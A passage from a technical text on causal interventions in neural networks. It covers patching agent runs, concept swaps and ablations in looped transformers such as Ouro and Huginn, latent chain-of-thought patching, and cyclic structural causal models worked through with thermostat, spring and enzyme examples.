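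The step-level model predicts a failure rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95%, or 27%. A result near 27% would support treating "refund" and "refuse" as the only relevant actions for this patch. A result of 50% would mean that the labels leave out something important in the wording. To check this, the researcher could force the exact texts that the agent wrote under the patch into unpatched runs. Those runs should also fail about 50% of the time. If they don't, the restored runs are not faithful copies. Repeating step 3 while keeping the stored activations would show how much of the patch's effect bypasses the text.

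Shen and colleagues already have most of what this requires, since their agent uses an open-weight model in containers they can restore. Distinguishing a failure rate of 27% from one of 50% would take roughly 70 runs per condition, but distinguishing 27% from 32% would take about 1,300.

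## Intervening inside networks that reuse their layers

When a network reuses its own layers, the whole loop runs inside one forward pass, so it keeps nearly everything that makes a single pass easy to study. If a patch has no lasting effect in such a network, the cause can't be random sampling or a changed web page.

Looped transformers apply the same layers in repeated rounds, which gives them more computation without more weights. The rounds can also serve as reasoning steps, with intermediate results passed from one round to the next as hidden-state vectors. These results never appear as text, so researchers have to intervene on the vectors.

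### Finding a concept in Ouro and Huginn

Wang and Reid ran the same set of interventions on Ouro-2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125. Huginn has two opening layers, a core of four layers that they ran 16 times, and two closing layers, for a total of 68 virtual layers. Two differences affect how the models respond to interventions. Huginn re-injects the input, which Ouro does not do, and the models were trained differently. Ouro's training scored its next-token predictions at the end of every loop, while Huginn's scored only the output of the closing layers.

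To edit a concept, a researcher first has to know which direction in the activations represents it. Wang and Reid used a method called the Jacobian lens. For each virtual layer, they averaged over 1,000 texts how a small change in the state h there would change the state at a later target, such as the end of the loop. The average is a matrix J, which gives a direction d for every word:

J = average of ∂h_target/∂h
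d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

Here u is the vector that the output layer uses to score the word. Moving the state along d should make the word more likely at the target. Researchers can also use the lens to read a state. For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens gives words such as "footwear" in Ouro's first loop and "Italy" from the second loop on, although "Italy" is not in the prompt.

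### Swapping a concept

In the main experiment, the answer to each prompt depends on an intermediate concept. Wang and Reid took the state's component along that concept's direction, moved it to another concept's direction, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, replacing Italy with Japan should turn a question about the lira into one about the yen. Unlike in activation patching, the new value doesn't come from a second run. They made the swap at every token position and throughout a band of middle layers.

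Swapping activations in loops 2, 3 and 4 together changed the answer as predicted in 38% of 192 trials. Swapping them in only one loop worked in 21% of trials for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4. The confidence intervals for the single loops overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. For comparison, the swap worked in 42% of trials on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model that runs each layer once.

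A sustained intervention therefore works better on average than a one-off one, but the benefit depends on the kind of concept. Each category below had 48 trials:

| Loops with the swap | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Swapping countries in one loop works almost as well as swapping them in three. Wang and Reid point out that the directions for different countries are well separated (average cosine similarity 0.36), while those for months are not (0.67). But the directions for animals are almost as well separated (0.39), and single-loop swaps of animals mostly failed, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

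### Re-derivation and displacement

The single-loop swaps fail for two reasons, which Wang and Reid found by tracking how the model ranked the original and new answers after each loop. Without a swap, the original answer usually ranks first by the end of loop 2.

The loop 2 swaps that failed had usually worked at first. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Wang and Reid call this re-derivation, meaning that the later loops compute the original answer again.

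This can't happen after a swap in loop 4, because no loop follows. When those swaps failed, they came too late to displace the original answer, which already ranked first when the loop began. They raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. A swap in loop 3 has milder forms of both problems. When swaps in all three loops succeeded, the original answer ended at a median rank of 294.

Wang and Reid write that the later loops re-derive the answer from the raw context. But Ouro doesn't feed its input back in between loops, so the context can reach loop 3 only through the state at the end of loop 2. If a researcher replaced that entire state, at every position, with the state from a same-length prompt about Japan, the rest of the pass would be identical to the Japan run. The later loops can re-derive the answer only because the swap changes one direction and leaves the rest of the state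 intact, including whatever else it contains about Italy.

Ouro's training may explain the rebuilding. Each loop must end in a state from which the output layer can predict the next token, and the following loop must convert that state back into a form suited to further computation. When Wang and Reid used their averaged linear maps to carry "Italy" from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3, the concept became unrecognizable, although both states contained it.

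### An ablation with no effect

Wang and Reid also removed concepts instead of swapping them. They took 42 prompts that Ouro answered correctly and deleted the direction of the concept the answer depended on. In a wider version, they deleted the ten word directions that together best reconstructed the state at each layer and position. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| Deleted | In loop 2 only | In loop 4 only | In loops 2, 3 and 4 |
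|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's direction | 42 | 32 | 30 |
| An unrelated word's direction | – | – | 42 |
| Ten best-fitting directions | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten random words' directions | – | – | 37 |

Deleting the concept in loop 2 changed no answers, but swapping it for another concept in loop 2 alone changed 40 of 192, including 31 of 48 for countries. Ouro therefore does use the concept in loop 2, which a researcher who only tried deletion could have missed. Later loops can restore a deleted concept, whereas a swap puts a competing concept in its place.

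The ten-direction result supports the same conclusion less directly. It shows that later loops depend on something in the middle layers of loop 2 and can't rebuild it once enough is missing. But ten directions chosen to fit the state contain much more than one concept. They also probably account for more of the state than ten random directions do, so some of the damage may come from the size of the deletion. A control that removed an equally large part of the state would show whether it does.

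Most of these results also hold for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version of the model with further training on reasoning. Swaps succeeded in 35% of trials when made in the three loops together, and in 17%, 28% and 26% when made in a single loop. Deleting one direction in loop 2 left 97% of answers correct, and deleting ten left 11%.

### Huginn's window of two rounds

In Huginn, interventions had little effect before the last window. Wang and Reid edited the state in up to three windows, each close to the target of a different lens. A swap in the last window alone changed 25 of 192 answers, the same number as swaps in all three. A swap in the second-to-last window changed 5. Deleting ten directions in that earlier window left 27 of 28 answers correct, while deleting them in the last window left none correct.

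A wider deletion exposes Ouro's dependence on loop 2 but has almost no effect on Huginn's earlier window, probably because Huginn receives its input again at every round. To test this, Wang and Reid replaced the re-injected input partway through with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when only the last few of the 16 rounds received the new input. The old answer faded within about two rounds, and the new one ranked close to first within about four.

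Another test removed the injected input altogether from round 8 onward. The median rank of the answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one round and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. The network never ran without this input in training, so the collapse alone is weak evidence. Replacing the input gives stronger evidence because both inputs are normal ones. Huginn keeps recomputing the answer from the input rather than storing it, even though the answer is readable in all 16 rounds.

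A researcher can control Huginn for the rest of the pass by replacing the injected input from some round onwards. This is a sustained intervention, because every later round reads the new input. A change to the state has to come near the end.

### States that stop changing

Many looped models approach a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged. The next section covers the general theory of such equilibria. In a core of several layers, each layer's output settles to its own fixed point. Suppose the core has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and x is a fixed point, so B₂(B₁(x)) = x. Let y = B₁(x) be the state between the layers. Then B₁(B₂(y)) = B₁(x) = y, so y is a fixed point of the loop that starts at the second layer. Once the core reaches x, its state alternates between x and y.

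In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the states of four models settle as they loop. They ran each model for 128 loops on school maths problems and measured how far earlier states were from the last one. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use a loop all settled quickly, but those of Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. Ouro-1.4B was trained with only four loops, so it never had to remain stable for 128. Its predictions can settle even though its state does not. In the larger Ouro, Wang and Reid found that the third loop's top prediction already matched the final one for 92% of tokens.

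Convergence also helps explain why early edits to Huginn fade. Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that when a network without re-injected input converges to an attracting fixed point, the influence of its starting state shrinks exponentially. A small edit near such a point also shrinks, just as temperature differences halve at every step of the thermostat agent. Re-injecting the input preserves the input's influence, but the edit still fades.

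Huang and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per round, and found that tokens later in the sequence often settled before earlier ones. At a given round, one token may therefore have settled while another has not.

### Why measurements after convergence are uninformative

Once a looped network's state stops changing, experiments on the remaining loops can't show how it found the answer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this tail blindness in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (July 2026). To prove it, let G be one loop for a fixed input, so that h_{t+1} = G(h_t), and suppose the state reaches a fixed point h* at loop τ.

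1. Because G(h*) = h*, applying G any number of times to h* gives h* again. Skipping any of the loops after τ therefore leaves the answer unchanged.
2. From loop τ onwards the state is always h*. Any quantity computed from the state, such as an attention pattern, a feature's activity or the derivative of G, is therefore the same at every later loop.
3. Neither fact depends on the states before τ, so networks that reached h* by different routes can give identical results.

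Suppose one network adds four numbers, one per loop, and another adds all four in the first loop. Both then hold the total until loop 10. In both networks, skipping loop 7 changes nothing, and loops 7 and 8 look the same. The first network does work step by step, but a researcher might conclude from these results that neither does.

The result also holds approximately. If the state still moves by at most ε per loop, the states before and after k skipped loops differ by at most kε. As long as the remaining loops don't amplify differences, the final state also changes by at most kε.

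Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers on two simple tasks with binary digits. All of them solved inputs of the training length perfectly, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. In all 50 models that had solved enough examples to be tested, skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong. The test therefore couldn't distinguish models that had learned a general method from those that hadn't.

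The theorem applies only to loops after convergence, so it covers Huginn's late rounds much better than Ouro's four loops. To study the earlier loops, Zhang and colleagues record when the decoded output at each position reaches its final value and stays there. In models that compute running products of permutations, the solved part of the sequence grows by a roughly constant number of positions per loop. Zhang and colleagues confirm this by patching. When they replace the state at one position and loop, then run the remaining loops, no earlier position is damaged, and later positions are damaged only if the network hadn't solved them yet.

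### Some networks keep a patch

A looped network may keep a one-off patch or undo it in later loops. Zhang and colleagues copied the solved part of one input's run into another input's run and let the network continue. One model kept 97–100% of the transplanted answers, while another restored the second input's own answers at 99% of positions. Both were small looped transformers with similar tasks, so whether a network repairs its state depends on what it learned. Most of the models they tested did not repair it.

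*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) also found patches with lasting effects. The researchers trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations, such as from a person to an employer to a city. In 64 questions with 14 steps each, they replaced the state at the fifth relation with one from a question that had the same relations but a different starting point. In 73.4% of cases, the final answer matched the one the replacement state would lead to. The training questions had at most 11 steps, so the network was reusing a learned procedure on a longer problem.

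In another of Liang and colleagues' models, each relation's state changes after the network applies that relation. When they gave the 14th relation its later, "consumed" state too early, the network took the correct step in only 9.4% of cases, even though the input still contained the relation. Adding the average difference between unused and consumed states, measured at earlier positions, restored accuracy to 93.8%. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. Decoding a relation from a state therefore doesn't show that the network can still use it.

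Loops that share weights may not be interchangeable, so a patch has to match the loop as well as the layer and the position. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, lightly fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B on stories in which people pass on a letter, then asked who held it after eight transfers. The model answered none of 256 questions correctly by itself and 251 correctly when a trained linear layer adjusted its state before loops 2, 3 and 4. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the adjusted run's fourth loop into the unadjusted run gave 248 correct answers, while copying patterns from the wrong loop gave none.

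### Chains of thought without text

Latent chain-of-thought models produce a series of vectors where other models would write reasoning in words. Each vector becomes part of the input for what follows, so this is a version of the token loop whose "tokens" are hidden states. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (February 2026), Liang and Pan studied small models trained with one such method, CODI. A CODI model learns from a teacher that writes out its reasoning, but the model itself produces six thought vectors between a start and an end marker before it answers.

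The task starts with three numbers and works with remainders after division by 50:

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)
s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and the answer s₃ is 16. Doubling x₂ to 8 changes s₂ to 25 and the answer to 26. The researchers ran the model on the altered input and restored activations from the original run one at a time. Restoring the start marker's activation after the second layer recovered the right answer every time. Restoring the first thought vector recovered about 80% of answers and the second about 70% in the earlier layers. Patching later thoughts recovered none, although a simple classifier could read s₂ from all six thoughts.

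Liang and Pan conclude that the computation that matters happens early. Their other experiments suggest that the later thoughts also hold usable copies. They blocked the answer position from attending to the markers and thoughts, except for one at a time, and compared this with replacing that item's state by one from a prompt with a different s₂:

| Item | Accuracy when it is the only one visible | Answers that follow a replaced state |
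|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Thought 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Thought 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Thought 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Thought 6 | 28% | 0% |

Replacing the start marker's state nearly always changes the answer, even though the marker by itself is almost useless to the answer position. The replacement changes the later thoughts, which the answer position reads. Replacing thought 5 leaves the first four thoughts unchanged, and they still contain the old value. The result for thought 5 is therefore compatible with it holding a usable copy of the value that the earlier copies outweigh. Patching thoughts 3 to 6 together would show how much these copies contribute when they agree.

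The input x₃ takes a different route. Restoring it at the thought vectors recovered no answers, but restoring it at the answer position recovered all of them, because the model reads x₃ directly from the prompt. The null result at the thought vectors is convincing for this input because restoring x₃ worked at the answer position and classifiers find almost no trace of x₃ in the thought vectors.

With four or more multiplications, usually only the last one or two intermediate results are readable, so a high-level model that includes every step would be wrong for these problems. Liang and Pan explain that many steps erase information. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders modulo 50, so much of what came before no longer affects the answer. Modulo 41, which is prime, multiplying by any number from 1 to 40 keeps all the values distinct. When the models worked modulo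 41, their accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

### When a null result is convincing

If ablating content in one loop has no effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. A stronger test extends the ablation to all the remaining loops, removes more directions, and checks at each later loop whether the content has returned. The ablation also has to start before the network converges. If the answers stay the same under these conditions, and a matching swap doesn't change them, the network probably doesn't need the content for those prompts.

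Making a swap stronger does not replace applying it in more loops. Doubling the strength of Ouro's three-loop swap reduced its success rate from 38% to 7%, perhaps because it pushed the states too far from normal. The network must also be able to do the task. Huginn answered only 44% of the swap experiment's prompts correctly without any intervention, so the low success rate of its swaps partly reflects questions it couldn't answer anyway.

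The Jacobian lens can also miss content that the network is holding for later, because it finds directions by their effect on a later state that leads to the next token. Wang and Reid acknowledge that it cannot distinguish an idle concept from an absent one. To find idle content, a researcher would have to let the model keep writing and measure the effects on later tokens.

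## Causal models with cycles and equilibria

Causal models with cycles can describe a settled state, such as a looped network's state after convergence, without unrolling the steps that led to it. With a good cyclic model, a researcher can find the long-run effect of a sustained intervention by solving a few equations instead of simulating thousands of steps. However, a cyclic model may have no solution or more than one, and an intervention can change how many there are.

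### Several solutions or none

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, define a structural causal model by one equation for each variable:

x_i = f_i(x, e)

Here x stands for all the model's variables and e for independent random inputs with fixed probabilities. The function f_i may use any of the variables, including x_i. The model is cyclic if a path of arrows from cause to effect leads from a variable back to itself. A solution is a set of random variables that satisfies all the equations with probability 1.

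An earlier paper, *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016), includes the equation x = x − x² + 1, which simplifies to x² = 1, so x can be 1 or −1. The model has no random inputs, but the equation does not determine how often each value occurs, so x could always be 1, always be −1, or depend on a coin toss. With two variables, the equations x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ hold for any shared value, but changing the first to x₁ = x₂ + 1 leaves no solution.

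An equation with the same variable on both sides can also be harmless. For example, x = −x + e₁ + e₂ is another way of writing x = (e₁ + e₂)/2. Bongers and colleagues say a variable has a self-cycle only if its equation fails to give it exactly one value, given the other variables and the random inputs.

### Interventions that remove a solution

An acyclic model still has exactly one solution after a hard intervention, which sets a variable to a constant, but a cyclic model may not. The 2016 paper gives this example, in which the random inputs follow a normal distribution:

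x₁ = x₂ + e₁
x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂
x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

Substituting the third equation into the second cancels x₁ and leaves x₂ = e₂ + e₃. This determines x₁ and x₃, so the model has one solution. If x₃ is fixed at 1, the first two equations combine into x₁ = x₁ + 1 + e₁ + e₂, which holds only if e₁ + e₂ = −1. That has probability zero, so the model no longer has a solution. If x₂ is also fixed at 1, the model has a solution again, with x₁ = 1 + e₁.

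The variables x₁ and x₂ increase each other, and x₃ normally cancels the increase. Holding x₃ fixed removes the only limit on this feedback. The original solution doesn't show this, so a researcher who checked only that the unmodified model has one solution would miss it.

### Unique solvability and simple models

A model is uniquely solvable for a group of its variables if the group's equations have exactly one solution for any values of the variables outside the group and almost all values of the random inputs. If this holds for all the variables together, the model gives one probability distribution for observations. Activation patching requires this property.

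Interventions require a stronger condition. Fixing x₃ in the example leaves x₁ and x₂ to be solved as a pair, and the model is not uniquely solvable for that pair. Bongers and colleagues therefore define a *simple* model as one that is uniquely solvable for every group of its variables. The remaining variables in such a model have one solution whichever variables a researcher fixes.

All acyclic models are simple, and so are many cyclic ones. Take two linear equations, x = py + e₁ and y = qx + e₂. Substituting the second into the first gives x = pq·x + p·e₂ + e₁, which has one solution unless pq = 1. The model is therefore simple even when the loop is strong, as with pq = −5. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) describes simple models as allowing "sufficiently weak" cycles, a phrase that can mislead.

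| Property | Acyclic models | Cyclic models in general | Simple models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution for observations, for each hard intervention and for each counterfactual | yes | not always | yes |
| A researcher can hide any variables and keep the predictions for the rest | yes | not always | yes |
| An effect of one variable on another implies a path of arrows between them | yes | not always | yes |
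| The graph shows which variables must be independent | yes | not always | yes, by a weaker rule |

To hide a variable, a researcher solves its equation and substitutes the result into the other equations. If the original model is simple, the smaller model makes the same predictions about the remaining variables, including when a researcher intervenes on them. The smaller model is then an exact causal abstraction of the original, with an alignment map that drops the hidden variable.

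The third row fails in an artificial example from Bongers and colleagues. In it, x₁ is random, and the equation for x₃ is x₃ = x₃, which allows any value. The equation for x₂ is x₂ = 1 if x₁ and x₃ are equal, and x₂ = x₂ + 1 otherwise. The second case has no solution, so x₃ has to equal x₁. A fourth variable, x₄, copies x₃, so fixing x₁ at 5 makes x₄ equal 5, although no path of arrows leads from x₁ to x₄.

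For the last row, the standard rule in acyclic models is d-separation, which predicts from the graph that two variables are independent once certain others are known. When two independent causes feed into different parts of a nonlinear loop, d-separation predicts that they are independent given the variables in the loop, but they can be dependent. Simple models satisfy σ-separation, which predicts fewer independences around loops. In some cases, such as when all the variables are discrete, they also satisfy d-separation.

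### From a process that settles to a cyclic model

A cyclic equation is easier to interpret if it describes where a process ends up. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, show how to derive such equations:

1. Write one differential equation per variable, giving its rate of change as a function of the variables that affect it.
2. Set every rate of change to zero, and label each equation with the variable whose rate it gave.
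3. Solve each equation for the variable in its label.

Researchers need the labels to know which equation to replace when they intervene to fix a particular variable. The equations give the equilibrium even without the labels.

One of their examples is a row of weights joined by springs between two walls, with friction. Suppose there are two weights, the springs are identical, and the walls are at 0 and 3. At rest, each weight is midway between its neighbours:

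Q₁ = Q₂/2
Q₂ = (Q₁ + 3)/2

The solution is Q₁ = 1 and Q₂ = 2. If someone holds the second weight at 2.5, the first settles at 1.25. If someone holds the first at 0.5, the second settles at 1.75. Each position affects the other, and the cyclic model predicts both effects correctly. Friction does not appear in these equations, so weights in air and weights in syrup have the same model, although they take very different times to settle. A researcher therefore cannot use the model to work out how long to wait.

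The derivation works only if the process is stable, which Mooij and colleagues define as reaching the same equilibrium from every starting state. For step 3, they also require that each variable settle at a single value when all the others are held fixed, whatever the fixed values are. If this second condition holds both before and after an intervention, intervening on the differential equations and then deriving the cyclic model gives the same result as deriving the model and then intervening on it. Causal abstraction is defined by the same kind of comparison. If the process is also stable after the intervention, the model's solution is the equilibrium that the process reaches.

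A process that settles on its own may not settle after an intervention, because the intervention may remove whatever made it settle. An intervention can also make a process settle when it otherwise wouldn't. In a standard model of rabbits and wolves, the two populations rise and fall forever, so no equilibrium model describes them. Suppose a gamekeeper holds the number of wolves constant. Above a certain number of wolves, the rabbits die out. At exactly that number, the rabbit population stays at whatever size it already is. Mooij and colleagues write that the rabbits settle at zero for every other number of wolves, but in their equation the rabbits multiply without limit when there are fewer wolves than that.

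A loop may not settle even if its equations have only one solution. If the thermostat agent's response is 2.1 times the difference from its goal, it has one equilibrium, at about 20.5 degrees. But each step multiplies the reading's difference from that equilibrium by −1.1, so the reading swings further and further away unless it starts exactly there.

### The thermostat agent at equilibrium

At equilibrium the reading o no longer changes, so the action a and the sun's warming d cancel. With g for the goal and k for the strength of the response, as before:

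a = k(g − o)
0 = a + d

The second equation gives a = −d. Putting this into the first gives o = g + d/k. With k = 0.5, g = 20 and d = 1, the reading settles at 22 and the action at −1. The table shows the effect of sustained changes.

| Sustained change | Reading in the long run | Action in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | −1 |
| Goal raised to 24 | 26 | −1 |
| Response k raised to 1 | 21 | −1 |
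| Sun adds 2 degrees per step | 24 | −2 |
| Reading held at 25 | 25 | −2.5 |
| Action held at 0 | no equilibrium | 0 |
| Action held at −1 | stays at its starting value | −1 |

As with the sustained patch, the goal has no long-run effect on the action. Only the sun does, unless someone holds the reading fixed.

In the last two rows, fixing the action leaves the room without a unique equilibrium. With the action at 0, the room warms by 1 degree at every step and never settles. With the action at −1, the agent cancels the sun's warming, so every temperature is an equilibrium and the room stays at its current one. This happens because the room's equation, in the form used by Bongers and colleagues, is o = o + a + d, which has either no solution or infinitely many once the action is given. The reading has a self-cycle, and the model is not simple, although it has exactly one solution when nobody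 intervenes.

A more realistic room also loses heat through its walls. Suppose it loses 0.1 degrees per step for each degree it is warmer than the outside, which is at 20 degrees. The room's equation at equilibrium becomes o = 30 + 10a. An action of 0 now gives 30 degrees, and an action of −1 gives 20. The model is simple, and every row of the table has an equilibrium. The goal also affects the action slightly. Raising it from 20 to 24 moves the settled reading from 21.7 to 25 and the settled action from −0.83 to −0.5.

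The improvement can matter more in theory than in practice. If the room loses only 0.01 degrees per step for each degree, an action of 0 leads to an equilibrium at 120 degrees, but approaching it would take hundreds of steps. Over the first ten steps, this room behaves almost exactly like the room with no equilibrium.

The leaky room also shows why the equations of an equilibrium model are not update rules. Alternately computing the reading from o = 30 + 10a and the action from a = 0.5(20 − o) would multiply the error by −5 each round. The real room settles because its temperature changes only slightly per step. Some authors do interpret cyclic equations as update rules, but a model derived from an equilibrium does not contain the original steps.

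### Perfect adaptation

After the goal changes, the action responds at first and then returns to its old value. Blom and Mooij (2021) call this perfect adaptation in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*. A perfectly adapted variable responds to a lasting change, then returns to its original value as the system settles. Their examples include a filling bathtub, a viral infection and a chemical reaction network. In a bathtub with the tap running, widening the drain makes water leave faster at first. The water level then falls until the outflow again equals the inflow from the tap, so the wider drain permanently changes the level but not the outflow.

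To find such cases without simulation, Blom and Mooij use the economist Herbert Simon's method of causal ordering, which matches each equation to a variable it can determine. In the thermostat example without heat loss, the action is the only unknown in the room's equation, 0 = a + d, so that equation determines the action. The agent's equation, a = k(g − o), then determines the reading. The resulting order is sun → action → reading. No path leads from the agent's equation to the action, so changing the goal changes the long-run reading but not the long-run action. From step to step, by contrast, the agent's equation determines the action and the room's equation determines the next reading.

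This reversal can mislead anyone who infers causes from settled data. Blom and Mooij consider a simple method called Local Causal Discovery, which looks for three variables C, X and Y with these properties:

- X does not cause C
- C and X are dependent, and so are X and Y
- C and Y are independent once X is known

A researcher using the method then concludes that X causes Y. Suppose the researcher records many settled rooms in which the goals vary at random and sunlight is one of several sources of heat. Let C be the sunlight, X the action and Y the reading. The action depends on the total heat, and the reading is g − a/k, or g − 2a. Once the action is known, sunlight therefore gives no further information about the reading. All the conditions hold, so the researcher concludes that the action causes the reading.

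In the data, rooms whose agents cool by 1 degree more are 2 degrees warmer on average. But holding the action at −2 in the room from the table would cool it by 1 degree per step without end. A researcher who mistook the correlation for the effect of cooling would instead expect a room with a goal of 20 degrees to reach 24 degrees when the action is held at −2. Blom and Mooij propose that perfect adaptation may explain why methods that infer causal arrows from data on proteins in cells sometimes produce arrows that disagree with the accepted biological networks.

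### Constraints that hold under some interventions

When the action is fixed at −1, the final temperature depends on the starting temperature, which is not in the equilibrium equations. A structural causal model cannot represent this, because fixing a variable only replaces that variable's equation and never adds one. Causal constraints models, which are more general, can represent it because each constraint pairs an equation with a list of the interventions under which it holds. For the thermostat, "the reading equals its starting value" would be a constraint that holds only while the action is fixed at −1.

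A basic enzyme reaction shows that the problem isn't peculiar to thermostats. A substrate S flows in at a constant rate and binds to free enzyme E to form a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product P and the free enzyme, and the product gradually disappears. If all the rate constants are 1, the rates of change are:

S: 1 − S·E + C
E: 2C − S·E
C: S·E − 2C
P: C − P

The second and third rates differ only in sign, so setting all four rates to zero gives only three different conditions, C = 1, P = 1 and S·E = 2, for four unknowns. Any S and E whose product is 2 gives an equilibrium.

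The missing condition is that the reaction neither creates nor destroys enzyme, so E + C stays at its starting total. The system settles at E = 1 and S = 2 if the total is 2, and at E = 2 and S = 1 if it is 3. The complex and the product end at 1 in both cases, so they adapt perfectly to the amount of enzyme. With a total of 1 or less, there is no equilibrium, because the enzyme can't process the substrate as fast as it arrives.

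Simply adding E + C = 2 to the model would give wrong predictions about some interventions. If an experimenter holds the free enzyme at 3 by adding or removing it, the system settles at C = 1 and S = 2/3. The total is then 4 instead of 2, because enzyme has entered from outside. The total stays at 2 if the experimenter fixes the substrate or the product instead.

An intervention can also create a new constraint. Holding C at 1 makes S and E change at the same rate, so the difference between them stays at its starting value and determines where they settle. Holding C at any other value makes the difference keep growing or shrinking, so the system has no equilibrium. The thermostat follows the same pattern when its action is fixed.

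To use the extra flexibility of a causal constraints model, a researcher has to know which constraints hold under which interventions, and that knowledge usually comes from the equations of the process itself. The model can summarize a process the researcher already understands, but it can rarely be inferred from equilibrium data alone.

### Counterfactuals and softer interventions

Hard interventions cut a variable off from its causes. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, study changes that keep those causes in play. A shift-scale intervention multiplies a variable's mechanism by a number α and adds a number β:

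x_i = α·f_i(x, e) + β

Setting α to 0 gives a hard intervention. Setting it to 1 only shifts the variable, as steering does.

For counterfactuals, they use a twin model, which contains two copies of every variable that share the same random inputs. One copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened under the intervention. Take this loop:

x = 0.5y + e₁
y = 0.4x + e₂

Suppose someone observes x = 2.5 and y = 3. The equations then give e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 2. To find what would have happened if x's mechanism had produced 1 more, we keep these inputs, add 1 to the equation for x, and solve x = 0.5y + 2 together with y = 0.4x + 2. This gives x = 3.75 and y = 3.5. The shift of 1 raises x by 1.25 because the increase in x also raises y, which raises x further.

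Such a question has one answer only if both copies have one solution. Saha and colleagues prove that this holds under two conditions:

- The original mechanisms are a contraction. If two states are a certain distance apart, applying all the mechanisms to both brings them closer by at least a fixed factor κ below 1, for every pair of states and all random inputs.
- Every scaling factor α is between −1 and 1. The shifts β can have any size.

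Adding β shifts any two states equally, so it leaves the distance between them unchanged, and multiplying by an α of size at most 1 can't increase it. The modified model is therefore still a contraction, and by a standard theorem, a contraction on a suitable space has exactly one fixed point. The same argument works for every group of variables, so the model is simple. The model also remains a contraction after several such interventions in turn, because the product of factors between −1 and 1 is still between −1 and 1.

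In the loop above, κ is 0.5. Multiplying the mechanism of x by 5 violates the second condition, and with the same inputs the equations combine into x = x + 10, which has no solution. Multiplying it by 3 also violates the condition, but the equations still have one solution (x = 15, y = 8), so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The first condition is the more demanding one. The thermostat without heat loss must fail it because its model isn't simple. The leaky room has a simple model but also fails, because a change of 1 in the action moves the settled reading by 10 degrees, so the guarantee doesn't apply even to small factors. For example, a factor of −0.2 is well within the limits, but multiplying the agent's response by it makes the agent heat the room slightly when the room is too warm, just enough to cancel the loss through the walls. The equations then combine into o =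 o + 10, so there is no equilibrium.

Saha and colleagues work directly with the equations, without assuming a particular process behind them, so they do not establish whether the real system would have reached a counterfactual equilibrium. If the equations came from a process like the leaky room's, a researcher would still have to check that the process remains stable after the intervention.

### Whether equilibrium models support interventions

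Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (Dash, 2005) compares two ways to model an intervention. The first is to let the system settle, build a causal model of the settled state, and then fix a variable in that model. The second is to fix the variable first and then let the system settle. Dash argues that the two sometimes give different models, and that fixing the variable first gives the right one because a real experimenter intervenes on the process, not on a model of its settled state.

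The thermostat without heat loss is a good example of Dash's point. The model built by causal ordering has a = −d and o = g − 2a. Fixing the action at −2 gives a reading of 24 in that model, but causes endless cooling in the real room. The model gets the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size, and more data from the settled system would only make the researcher more confident in the error. Dash had already warned against relying on causal models of this kind in his thesis, *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (2003).

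Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, rejects the standard behind this criticism, that a causal model is adequate only if it makes no systematically false predictions about interventions on any of its variables. Weinberger argues that some equilibrium systems have two incompatible causal models, one that is right when someone fixes a certain variable and another that is right when they let it vary. The second model fails to predict what happens if someone fixes the variable, but Weinberger sees no reason to prefer the first.

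The thermostat supports this view too. Instead of overriding the agent, someone could bring the action to −2 by adding another source of heat and waiting. The agent remains in control, and once its action settles at −2, the reading is 24, as the causal ordering model predicts. The model's prediction is wrong only when the agent is overridden. In Blom and Mooij's framework, fixing a variable means replacing the equation that the ordering matched to it. The action is matched to the room's equation, which an added heat source changes. Overriding the agent replaces the agent's equation instead. So "set the action to −2" is ambiguous until the researcher specifies which mechanism changes.

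Weinberger's conclusion fits causal abstraction, where a high-level model only has to be right about a stated set of interventions. The model of vote totals was acceptable for the same reason, although it could not represent forcing one person's vote. It would be too strict to reject an equilibrium model that correctly predicts the effects of goals and sunlight just because it fails when someone overrides the agent.

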